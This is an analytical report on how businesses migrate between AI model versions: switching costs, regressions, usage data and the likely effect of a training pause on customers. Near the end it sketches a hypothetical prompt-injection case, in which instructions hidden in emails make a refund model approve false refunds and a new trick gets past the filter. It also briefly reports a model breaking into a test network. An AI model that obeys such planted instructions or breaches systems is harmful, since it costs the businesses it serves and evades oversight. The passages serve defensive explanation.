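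How much a regression matters depends on the software that receives the answer. When Xu and Wu ignored small differences in formatting, the 3.9-point drop in instruction-following from GPT-5.5 to Sol almost disappeared. A person reading Sol's answers might not notice these differences, but they would affect the retailer's forwarding code. Sol also produced about 48% more output per question on this test, which would raise a customer's bill if the price per token (a word fragment) stayed the same.

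Testing each question once isn't enough to find these problems. Xu and Wu counted 202 regressions across the nine comparisons in the table. When they picked one answer at random from each model, a right answer turned into a wrong one in only 87 of those cases, and in 88 others where the full 50 trials showed no regression. A company that tests once would therefore miss more than half the regressions, and about half of those it flagged wouldn't show up in repeated trials.

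These rates are probably higher than most businesses would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often give inconsistent answers, and they didn't adapt the prompts to each model, as Tursio did to solve its problems. When a model already gets a task right almost every time, such as sorting simple emails, fewer answers are likely to change.

Whether a new model version improves on the old one can depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well successive models grade whether a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, the share of grades that matched human ones fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 mini. With another prompt and the same passages, it rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Other families did better. For example, Google's Flash-Lite models improved with each release under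 both prompts.

A company could in theory use the new model for most requests and send the risky ones back to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with small open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), and found no warning sign that worked for every task and every update. The signs they tested also require access to a model's internal calculations, which customers of closed models don't have. This approach also works only while the old model stays in service.

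### What fine-tuned applications lose

Migration is hardest for companies that fine-tuned a model. In Kim's data, their migrations took a median of 693 new lines of code, compared with six for applications that only send prompts, although only 62 migrations involved fine-tuned models. These companies keep their training examples, but they have to fine-tune and test the new model from scratch.

Most OpenAI customers will soon be unable to do that. In May 2026, the company announced it was winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service. It will accept no new training jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027, and eight days later it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with every fine-tuned version of them. One customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that this hurts the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

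A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4o can replace it by writing a longer prompt for a general model or by using its examples to train an open-weight one. Microsoft will run fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until March 31, 2027, but customers had to start fine-tuning there by March 2026. Such a company would probably welcome a training-only pause if it also stopped retirements. The company may still have a use for a better model but have invested too much in the old one to move.

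### When staying is the sensible choice

A business gains from an upgrade when

monthly gain × months of use > switching cost.

The monthly gain includes better results and lower bills, after subtracting any harm from regressions. The months of use end when the business would have to migrate again.

A hypothetical company would have to spend $60,000 on tests, new prompts and a careful release to switch to a new model. The new model would be worth $4,000 a month to the company over the 12 months it expects to use it, or $48,000 in total. That is less than the cost of switching, so the company stays on its old version, even though it would be $48,000 better off with the new one if the upgrade were free.

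Someone who knew the switching cost and the months of use, but not the gain, could infer from the company's decision to stay only that switching would gain it less than $5,000 a month ($60,000 divided by 12). The gain might be $4,900 a month or nothing, or the new model might be worse for the company's purposes.

A retirement changes the decision because the company can no longer avoid the cost of moving. Suppose a company has just moved to the newest model, and retirements will force it to migrate once a year at $60,000 each time. Each new model is worth $4,000 a month more than the one before. If a pause stopped both new models and retirements, the company would save $60,000 a year, but it would lose gains of $48,000 in the first year, $96,000 in the second and $144,000 in the third. A one-year pause would leave it $12,000 better off and a three-year pause $108,000 worse off, so even a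 company that never upgrades by choice can lose money from a long pause.

### Skipping versions

Frequent releases give companies a reason to skip some of them. Suppose a provider releases a model every three months, and each one is worth $2,000 a month more than the last. Migrating still costs $60,000 from any older version. The table shows the average monthly cost of different upgrade habits, including the gains the company misses while it uses an older model.

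| The company moves to | Cost of migrations | Gains missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every release | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Every second release | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Every fourth release | $5,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| Every eighth release | $2,500 | $7,000 | $9,500 |

The cheapest of these four habits is to migrate once a year and skip three out of four releases. A company that did this would appear to be behind for most of the year, even though each migration brings it $8,000 a month. A pause in new releases would cost it nothing until its next planned migration, when the best available model would be a smaller improvement than it had expected.

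Skipping versions can also mean fewer changes to deal with. In Xu and Wu's maths test, a customer who moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to Sol would have seen 47 reliable changes per 100 questions, counting both improvements and regressions. A customer who went straight to Sol would have seen 15, partly because some of the changes cancelled out. OpenAI now sends GPT-4o customers to gpt-6-luna, skipping the entire GPT-5 line.

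Fast progress can therefore cause some of the inertia that people take as evidence that progress doesn't matter. A company that expects a much better model in two months has little reason to spend $60,000 on switching to the current one. A pause would remove this reason to wait. If the company in the first example knew that no new model would arrive for three years, it could expect to use the best existing one for 36 months and gain $144,000 instead of $48,000, so it would upgrade. Companies that were behind when a pause began could keep improving for a while by switching to better models that already existed.

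### If migration becomes automatic

The cost of changing models depends partly on whether software can do the work. OpenAI now tells customers they can ask Codex, its coding agent, to migrate a project to the recommended replacement, as it did for GPT-5.5 and again for the GPT-5.6 family. Codex changes the model's name and adapts the prompts. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* tells it to stop and report the problem in some cases, such as when it can't work out which prompts belong to the model.

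Many developers already use AI for at least part of this work. Kim found that 43% of the commits listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author, though this doesn't show how much the assistant did. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the model's answers. This suggests that automation has reduced the work of editing more than the work of testing, where Tursio and Verint put much of their effort. Testing can also take less work. Verint needs to mark answers by hand only once for each test set, and can then reuse the results to check other models.

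If automation cut the switching cost from $60,000 to $6,000, the company in the table would do best to take every release or every second one. It would look like an eager adopter even though its needs hadn't changed. Staying on an old version for a year would then be much stronger evidence of low dependence than it is now, because the company's gain from the new model would have to be below $500 a month. If automation makes migration cheap and businesses still don't upgrade, their upgrade dependence is probably low, but if they start to upgrade often, cost was holding them back.

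### Inertia as evidence of upgrade dependence

Even the limit of $5,000 a month holds only if the company compared the options and chose the better one. The developers in Kim's study who learned of a retirement from an error message hadn't compared them. A company also can't know what a new model is worth until it has tested it, and testing is part of the cost of switching. In a large firm, the engineering department may pay for the migration while the sales department gets the benefit. A bank might value the new model highly but need months to approve it.

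A company's inertia also isn't evidence of how it would respond to models that don't exist yet. A company that turned down an improvement worth $4,000 a month might switch for one worth $40,000. The insurer that is waiting for a better model has no old version to stay on. And a company can leave its email sorter alone for years while its programmers switch to each new model as it comes out.

When a company knows its options and still leaves a working application on an old model for a year, upgrading is probably worth little to that application compared with the cost of moving. A company that stood to gain $50,000 a month from a new model would be unlikely to wait a year to spend $60,000 on the move. StackBlitz, for example, went back to its abandoned prototype within weeks of getting access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

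The best evidence would come from people who can switch models easily. A programmer using Copilot can pick a new model from a menu and return to the old one the same day. If the programmer tries both and stays with the old one, it is probably because the new one isn't better for the work.

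## How quickly usage moves to new models, by kind of work

Developers who buy their models through OpenRouter can switch almost as easily as Copilot users. OpenRouter passes requests to hundreds of models from dozens of providers, so customers can switch by changing the model name in the request. It also publishes how many tokens each model handles, so outsiders can see how usage shifts when a new one comes out. When a new model costs the same as its predecessor, OpenRouter's customers move much of their work to it within days or weeks. But most of their tokens go to cheaper models that score well below the best available. Large companies also try new models quickly, though they tend to keep the old ones running.

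### Replacement at the same price

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's figures for 2025 with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and one works partly for Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

They compared customers' use of the leading models in the 20 days before and after a major release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, barely changed. A few months later, usage moved from 3.7 to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although a substantial amount of work stayed on 3.7. Fradkin had reported in an earlier paper, *Demand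 for LLMs* (2025), that usage of a new model rises quickly and then settles within weeks.

The list of popular models changes fast. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. None of them was available yet in February.

This switching doesn't show that customers depend strongly on new models, because they gave up very little to get them. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for 3.7, and OpenRouter's customers had almost no code to change. Someone who switches under those conditions expects the new model to be at least slightly better, but we can't tell from the switch whether the improvement was worth $10 a month or $10,000.

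A new model with a higher price is more informative. *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites data from Ramp, the corporate card company, on Anthropic's expensive Claude Fable 5. A month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens that customers bought from Anthropic and 11% of their spending, which implies that they paid about 1.9 times as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive of OpenAI's main models, had a larger share, about a quarter of OpenAI's tokens.

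Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reports that more of the start-ups he invests in now choose small, fine-tuned or open-weight models by default. He expects each new top model to win less usage than the one before. But one month is a short time to judge Fable 5, especially for companies that need to test a model before they use it.

### Work that moves and work that is new

Some releases bring in work that no older model on OpenRouter was doing. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, was fast and cheap but much less capable than the best models. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's total volume grew along with usage of the new model, while the other popular models lost little or nothing. The same thing happened in August 2025 with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that won a very large share of usage within a week. Usage of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the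 leading programming model at the time, kept growing at its earlier rate. Grok succeeded partly because users of Roo Code, a popular coding app, could use it for free.

The method has limits. OpenRouter was growing rapidly, so an older model could have lost customers to a new one while its total usage stayed level. Some of the apparently new work may also have come from customers who had been using Google's API, which OpenRouter's figures don't cover. And 20 days is too short to detect adoption by a company that tests a model for two months first.

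The Azure records show that established companies can move quickly too. The share of Azure's customers using each of the two most popular older models had been roughly flat until GPT-4o came out in May 2024, then immediately began to fall steeply. GPT-4o was a large improvement on those models, so this may not be typical of smaller upgrades.

A pause would affect these two kinds of release differently. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet hadn't been released, customers would have kept using 3.5 and missed the improvement, but some of the work done with Gemini 2.0 Flash might never have begun without that model, just as the insurer is waiting for a better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash wasn't a frontier model, though, so a pause that covered only frontier training might have allowed Google to build it.

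### How customers respond to price

Cheaper models also create new work, but probably not much in the short run. To isolate the effect of price, Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight models at different prices. When a host's price fell 1% relative to other hosts of the same model that day, it handled about 1.1% more tokens. Much of that extra work presumably came from the other hosts, so total demand must respond less than this. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so the estimate may overstate how sensitive customers themselves are to price.

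During 2025, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Over the previous two years, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen by a factor of about 1,000. Customers could have kept the same quality for a small fraction of the price, but on average they bought better models instead. This is some of the best evidence in the OpenRouter data that customers value improvement.

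The pattern seems to have changed in 2026. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60%. OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5%, so it earns less per token when customers choose cheaper models. According to Sacra, developers are increasingly replacing expensive frontier models with cheap open-weight ones for easier tasks, and the volume going to Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August. These are a private research firm's estimates, but they fit Tunguz's account.

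### Customers who stay with one model

Some customers keep using a model long after most others have left. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied this in *State of AI*, using more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in OpenAI. They could see the time, model and length of each request, but not its text.

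They divided each model's users into monthly cohorts and measured what share of each cohort used the model again in later months. Users who skipped a month and then came back counted as retained, so a cohort's retention could rise as well as fall.

Most users left quickly, but a few early cohorts stayed longer. About 40% of the users in Claude 4 Sonnet's May 2025 cohort and Gemini 2.5 Pro's June 2025 cohort were still using those models in month five, a much larger share than in later cohorts. GPT-4o mini's launch cohort, from July 2024, stayed far longer than any later one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no cohort that stayed unusually long, though it had brought OpenRouter a lot of new work.

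Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect. They suggest that some jobs are impossible until a new model can do them. Customers with such a job adopt that model as soon as it comes out, build their software around it and have little reason to leave. Later customers tend to have jobs that several models can do, so they switch more easily.

If this is right, the loyal customers depended on an upgrade once and now depend mainly on the model staying available, so a pause in new releases would do them little harm. But the data also fit the explanation that they stayed because nothing better had come out yet. Claude 4 Sonnet's May cohort reached its fifth month in October 2025, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on September 29. Gemini 2.5 Pro's June cohort reached its fifth month in November, when Google released Gemini 3. For most of those five months, neither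 cohort could have moved to a newer version of the same model.

The timing may also explain part of the gap between early and late cohorts. Claude 4 Sonnet's successor came out four months after the May users started, but only one or two months after the August users did, so the August users would probably have left sooner after starting even if they were equally loyal. A fairer comparison would follow both cohorts for several months after the successor's release, but the study ends in November 2025.

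Retention also counts users rather than how much they use a model, so a developer who moved 99% of their requests to Sonnet 4.5 and left one old script on Claude 4 Sonnet would still count as retained. Some customers might stay only because they don't have time to test a new model, although this should matter less than it did for Tursio because switching on OpenRouter is easy.

In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) compares the same retention figures with those for ordinary software companies, assuming that these companies keep roughly 90% of their customers through the first five months. The comparison can make AI models look easier to abandon than they are, because it counts upgrades as losses only for AI models. A customer who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 counts as lost to the older model, even though Anthropic still has the business, whereas a customer who gets a new version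 of ordinary software still counts as the same company's customer.

### Why OpenRouter's customers aren't typical

People choose OpenRouter partly because they want to try many models, so they are likely to switch often. Their usage would also look very different from a bank's. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's main customers as app developers, disproportionately young companies and start-ups. In late 2025, nearly half of its tokens went to programming and about 15% to roleplay, in which people write stories or talk to invented characters. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay made up more than half of open-weight model usage there.

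OpenRouter was also small compared with the providers it sends requests to. OpenAI's own API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, an online version of the study. At that rate, OpenAI would process 100 trillion tokens in about 12 days. Sacra estimates that OpenRouter has since grown to around 250 trillion tokens a month, but its figures still exclude large companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

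### Large companies add models without dropping old ones

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, examined a broader set of businesses in its *State of AI Engineering*. The report uses records from more than a thousand customers whose software calls language models. In March 2026, 22% of these customers used GPT-4o, which was still the most common model at almost two years old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed at 19%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 17% in its first month.

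Within a month, the new model had therefore spread about as widely as much older models, but it hadn't replaced them. Datadog concludes that its customers are quick to test new releases and slow to retire models already in production. More than 70% of the organisations used at least three models, so the same company could be counted in the figures for both GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6.

These percentages don't measure how much work each model does, because an organisation that sends a new model ten test requests counts as much as one that has moved all its work to it. In the Azure data, about half of the firms used a single model in mid-2025, and most of those using several still put more than 90% of their usage on one. If Datadog's customers behave similarly, some of the 17% were probably only trying Sonnet 4.6. Datadog also has a commercial interest because it sells tools for companies that run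 many models. It says its customers use cloud services more than most businesses do.

Surveys suggest that the speed of upgrading depends on the provider. a16z surveyed 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that 75% of the surveyed Anthropic customers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, while 46% of the OpenAI customers had GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. Many OpenAI customers kept earlier models because they had adopted them early and the models continued to "work well enough".

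Part of this gap is due to timing. When the survey came out on January 30, 2026, Sonnet 4.5 had been available for four months and GPT-5.2 for less than two. The respondents' companies all had revenue of at least $500 million, and the survey left out coding start-ups, which are probably among the fastest to upgrade. But the sample wasn't random, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may over-represent companies further ahead with AI. a16z has invested in OpenAI, but that doesn't seem to have biased this result, which is more favourable to Anthropic.

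An older survey found that companies upgraded faster. Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, 11% had changed provider and 23% hadn't changed models. Menlo concludes that companies move "en masse" to the best model rather than save money by using older ones as their prices fall.

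Menlo reports that within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. The shift was probably less sudden than it looks, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already been out for three months and many customers may have left 3.5 before Claude 4 appeared.

heise online's *Changing of the guard* reports that 61% of those asked in the same survey cited performance as a reason for switching, 36% price and 22% security and compliance. In Menlo's survey the year before, quoted by Willison (2024), 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. Only 11% of the 2025 respondents had changed provider, so if the question was only for them, the newer percentages are based on about 17 people. In any case, answers from customers who switched can't show how much the other 23% would have gained by switching.

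### Spending, tokens and applications

The surveys and usage records disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose a firm has ten applications that use language models:

| What the firm runs | Applications | Tokens per month | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on the newest large model | 1 | 2 billion | $5.00 | $10,000 |
| Document sorter on last year's small model | 1 | 7 billion | $0.20 | $1,400 |
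| Internal tools on a two-year-old model | 8 | 1 billion | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| **Share on the newest model** | **10%** | **20%** | | **81%** |

This firm is a late upgrader when measured by number of applications, because 90% of them still use old models, but an early upgrader when measured by spending. Datadog would count the firm once for each of the three models. In Menlo's survey, an executive thinking of the coding agent would say that the firm had upgraded.

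The difference is just as large in real data. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) multiplied each provider's tokens on OpenRouter by its average price. Over four weeks in spring 2026, Anthropic had 12.3% of the tokens but 46.3% of the estimated spending. Alibaba's Qwen models had slightly more tokens (12.7%) but only 4.6% of the spending, so customers paid about ten times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for Qwen. OpenRouter warns that its rankings don't measure users or spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same text.

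Spending is the best of these measures for estimating what a business would lose if its models disappeared, because the business must expect them to be worth at least what it pays. It's a worse guide to how much the business depends on upgrades. The firm in the table spends 81% of its budget on the newest model, but if the previous version could do the coding work almost as well for the same price, the firm would have lost very little from a pause. To measure that loss, we'd need to know how much more the firm would pay for the new model than for the old one. The Fable 5 figures come closer to this than the Sonnet figures do, because Fable 5 customers had to pay extra.

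### Most tokens go to cheap models, but not necessarily old ones

Tunguz calculates that 84% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's most popular models go to models below the state of the art. He counts a model as close to state of the art if its score on a combined index of benchmarks is within 10% of the best that week. Between November 2025 and May 2026, the share of tokens going to such models fell from about 17.5% to 14.6%. In one week of August 2026, six models handled 80% of the tokens. On average, they scored about 77% as high as the best model and cost $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

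This is too pessimistic for the market as a whole because, as Tunguz notes, the data leave out companies that buy frontier models directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But Demirer and colleagues found something similar on both OpenRouter and Azure. Even in the top tenth of OpenRouter's usage, ranked by model quality, much of the work went to models well below the best available.

Businesses don't need frontier models for a lot of their work, and supporters of a pause could cite these figures as evidence. But a cheap model may also be new. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 were all less than ten months old, and customers had replaced earlier cheap models as readily as expensive ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, had almost no usage left by then.

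These customers depend on models getting cheaper. Whether a pause would hurt them depends on whether developers could still train small models. If so, cheap models could still improve a lot. According to Tunguz, the best open-weight model averaged about 48% of the frontier score in the early part of his data and 71% in the later part. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them to imitate a larger one, and they could keep doing this with the best existing models.

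### Coding and security

Programmers are the clearest example of customers wanting the newest model. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year. Demirer and colleagues compared the average quality of the models people chose for 12 kinds of request, using an index on which the best model scored a little over 0.7. The average was highest for programming, at 0.51, and lowest for translation, at 0.32. The most popular programming model changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then 4 and then 4.5, each time immediately after the new version came out.

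Programmers also pay for quality. For most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, Anthropic's fairly expensive models received more than 60% of spending on programming requests. That figure excludes xAI, which gave its model away for part of that time. Among the large companies in a16z's survey, Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, and executives attributed this to rapid gains in the models' abilities since late 2024. We'd expect this if coding products have thresholds like the one that delayed Bolt.new.

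The pattern is similar for agents. In early 2025, most of the OpenRouter work in which models used other software went to GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained share quickly after its release at the end of September.

Programmers also use less capable models that are fast and cheap. One of these, Grok Code Fast 1, displaced Anthropic's models as the most popular choice for programming on OpenRouter. A programmer might use an expensive model to plan a change and a cheap one to make 50 routine edits. During a pause, that programmer would miss better models mainly for the planning.

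Security is harder to judge because none of these usage records or surveys measures it separately. In Tunguz's opinion, secure software design is one of the clearest cases in which the best available model justifies its price, but he gives no figures. The 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber are better evidence that a newer model can be worth having. We can't infer from them how many ordinary companies use such models, and OpenAI restricts access to its strongest ones. A few specialised security teams may therefore depend heavily on new models, while businesses that mostly need to install fixes on time may depend on them much less.

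### Customer service and document processing

In customer service, buyers seem more willing to keep an older model or choose a cheaper one. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in customer support, one of the first uses large companies adopted, and that early adopters of OpenAI's models often kept them. However, they didn't publish the age of the models used for support. Verint, for example, replaced its old model only as it neared retirement, and chose a cheaper successor over a more accurate one.

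Many companies don't choose a model for this work, because they buy a finished product. a16z's survey found a continuing shift towards such products across most uses. A retailer that uses Intercom's Fin gets whatever model Intercom has put in it, and may be moved to a newer one without knowing. A survey of which models the retailer uses would miss the change, even if it gave the retailer's customers better answers.

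Limited evidence suggests that businesses use small models to extract facts from documents and to sort documents. Datadog says that the leading teams use lightweight models for extraction and tagging and frontier models for combining information, but it doesn't publish how much of each kind of work each type of model handles. OpenRouter groups requests by subject, so its figures don't show document sorting separately. Translation is perhaps the nearest equivalent, since it is also routine work that can be done in large volumes. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation in late 2025, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (writing web pages to rank well in searches).

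Legal requests were even cheaper, at $0.16, yet legal users were among the quickest to adopt new models. Marketing users were slower, and many still hadn't moved to the latest version of their favourite model. So a business that pays very little for AI may still upgrade often if the new model is also cheap.

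## How long businesses could work with a frozen set of models

How much a pause would hurt customers depends partly on whether developers could still train small models and keep existing ones up to date. People who have proposed a pause disagree about both.

### What the proposals would stop

The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, is now mainly of historical interest because developers passed its limit, GPT-4, long ago. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) has proposed a treaty with a similar limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, and sets out a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants no one to build superintelligence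 (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until developers can do so safely.

PauseAI and MIRI set limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The number of FLOP used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it will be.

| Proposal | Models already in use | Post-training them | New smaller models | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
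| 2023 open letter | No restriction | Encouraged, to make them more accurate and safer | Allowed up to GPT-4's level | At least six months |
| PauseAI | May need approval | No separate rule | Approval needed above a size such as 1 billion parameters | Until developers can guarantee safety |
| MIRI draft | Allowed | Up to 10^23 FLOP | Up to 10^24 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22 | Potentially decades |

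The open letter describes a pause on training only. Under PauseAI's treaty, an international agency would have to approve both training and deployment. The text doesn't make clear whether the approval requirement would apply to models that businesses already use.

PauseAI's limits could also stop progress in cheap models. The treaty would ban a new general model if it had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4, unless the developer could guarantee its safety. Since GPT-4's level of performance is now cheap, quite small models presumably reach it, and the ban would cover their successors. A more recent text, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, calls for a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", which could also include post-training.

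For customers, the MIRI draft is closer to a training-only pause. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says people could continue to use models from before the agreement, however large. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already above the training limit in mid-2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But the draft also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips, which would affect what customers pay.

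Companies that run open-weight models themselves would face inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that using existing models would do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They added that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well. GPT-6 Astra has since broken into AISI's well-defended test network, so a government that adopted the draft today might take some current models out of service.

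*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint, describes a "hardwired pause" that could last a decade or more. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The pause would apply only to training, and its supporters want businesses to keep benefiting from inference.

Most of the calls in 2026 are for a slowdown rather than a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the employees who signed the July statement want the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a pause now. In a September letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on developers to agree on a common framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly,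 2026).

Anthropic's own delay is the closest of these to a training-only pause, though it covers only one company and one model. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. Smaller research projects continue.

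Amodei also wants a federal law that would slow development. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese version of the same article, a developer would have to wait 14 days after training a model before using it in research on more capable ones, and 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. Under either plan, customers would still get new models, but later. A regulator could also forbid developers to deploy a model that lacks adequate safeguards.

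### Knowledge that goes out of date

If the developers of a popular software library rename a function, a model trained before the change will keep using the old name, and programs that use that name will fail. The model will also lack information about this year's tax rates and last month's election.

Retrieval can make up for much of a frozen model's outdated knowledge. The company's software looks up the current documentation and adds it to the request, so the model can use information it wasn't trained on. Every proposal would allow this because it doesn't change the model's weights. Scher and colleagues explicitly exclude prompting from their definition of training methods.

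Verint's call-centre service, which supplied Claude 3 Haiku with documents for each question, suggests that retrieval can keep a model useful for at least two years. GPT-4o's continued popularity among Datadog's customers also suggests this. Neither case is good evidence about programming, where out-of-date knowledge probably does more harm. Providers have rarely kept a model running for more than two and a half years, so nobody has used one for ten.

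Retrieval also becomes more expensive as a model ages. Suppose a programming agent works with 20 libraries, and each has a 10% chance per year of changing in a way that breaks old code. Each library that has changed adds 3,000 tokens of new documentation to every request. At $1 per million tokens and a million requests a month, the company pays $3,000 a month for each changed library.

| Time since training | Libraries that have changed | Extra tokens per request | Extra cost per month |
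|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 3,000 | $3,000 |
| Two years | 4 | 12,000 | $12,000 |
| Ten years | 13 | 39,000 | $39,000 |

The company could reduce this cost by adding only the pages needed for each task. But the software has to identify those pages, and a short extract wouldn't be enough for the model to learn a programming language that didn't exist when it was trained.

Post-training would repair more of the gaps in a frozen model's knowledge. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Under MIRI's cap of 10^23 FLOP, a model with 100 billion parameters could therefore be trained on about 170 billion tokens. Training it on about 17 billion tokens, the equivalent of more than 100,000 books, would need no one's approval. That is probably enough to cover several years of changes in widely used software.

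A larger update would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, an online version of the same rules, counts 30 days without a reply as approval, although the inspectors' agency can ask for more time. As worded, the cap applies to each run, so a developer might try to repeat the update every year. The agency would then have to decide whether to add the runs together.

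The open letter would presumably have allowed such updates, but PauseAI's treaty is less clear about them. If a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train before the pause, any updated version would also exceed the limit, and a strict regulator might forbid it.

Developers could also train a new, smaller model on recent text. MIRI, citing earlier research, estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, and suspects that the recent rate is much faster. At the threefold rate, a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would need about 3 × 10^23 after two years. That is well below MIRI's limit for new models, and the training run would cost less than $1 million. Businesses could therefore still get a fresh model as good as DeepSeek-V3, but not one as good as the best models.

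All of these repairs except retrieval produce a new model version. Customers who accept the new version have to test it for regressions, just as they would without a pause.

### New attacks on an old model

A frozen model also gives attackers more time to study it. Suppose the retailer lets a model approve refunds, and fraudsters hide instructions to the model in their emails. They send 1,000 such emails a month and the model follows the instructions in 2% of them, so the retailer pays 20 false refunds. If it adds a filter that catches 90% of these emails, it pays two. If someone then finds a trick that gets past the filter and works on the model 30% of the time, the retailer pays 300 false refunds a month until it updates the filter.

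The retailer can stop this without retraining the model, either by updating the filter to catch the new trick or by requiring an employee to approve every refund above $50. But if the filter wrongly stops 1% of 100,000 ordinary emails a month, employees have to read an extra 1,000.

Scher and colleagues cite five studies to support their claim that the safeguards of current models are relatively easy to get around. This is evidence that models are already vulnerable, but it doesn't show how much easier a model becomes to attack as it gets older. A company that handles valuable transactions should probably assume that its filters will need constant work.

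Most proposals would allow that work. Training a filter with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1% of the approval threshold in MIRI's draft. The draft also lets the agency make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations. PauseAI would require approval for training models above a certain size and gives one billion parameters as an example, so a larger filter might have to wait for approval. Amodei's waiting periods include limited exceptions for safety work.

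Filters are less useful when the weakness is in the model's own work. A programming model may keep recommending a method that security researchers have since found unsafe. Retrieval can supply the new advice and automatic scanners can check the code, but post-training would fix the problem more thoroughly.

### Tools that change around the model

The software around a model can change even if the model doesn't. In the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed all three settings that control how random a model's answers are. A request to this version fails if it includes any of them, whichever model it is for. Customers with older models can use an earlier version of the API, where the settings still work, or follow Anthropic's advice to remove them and adjust the prompt.

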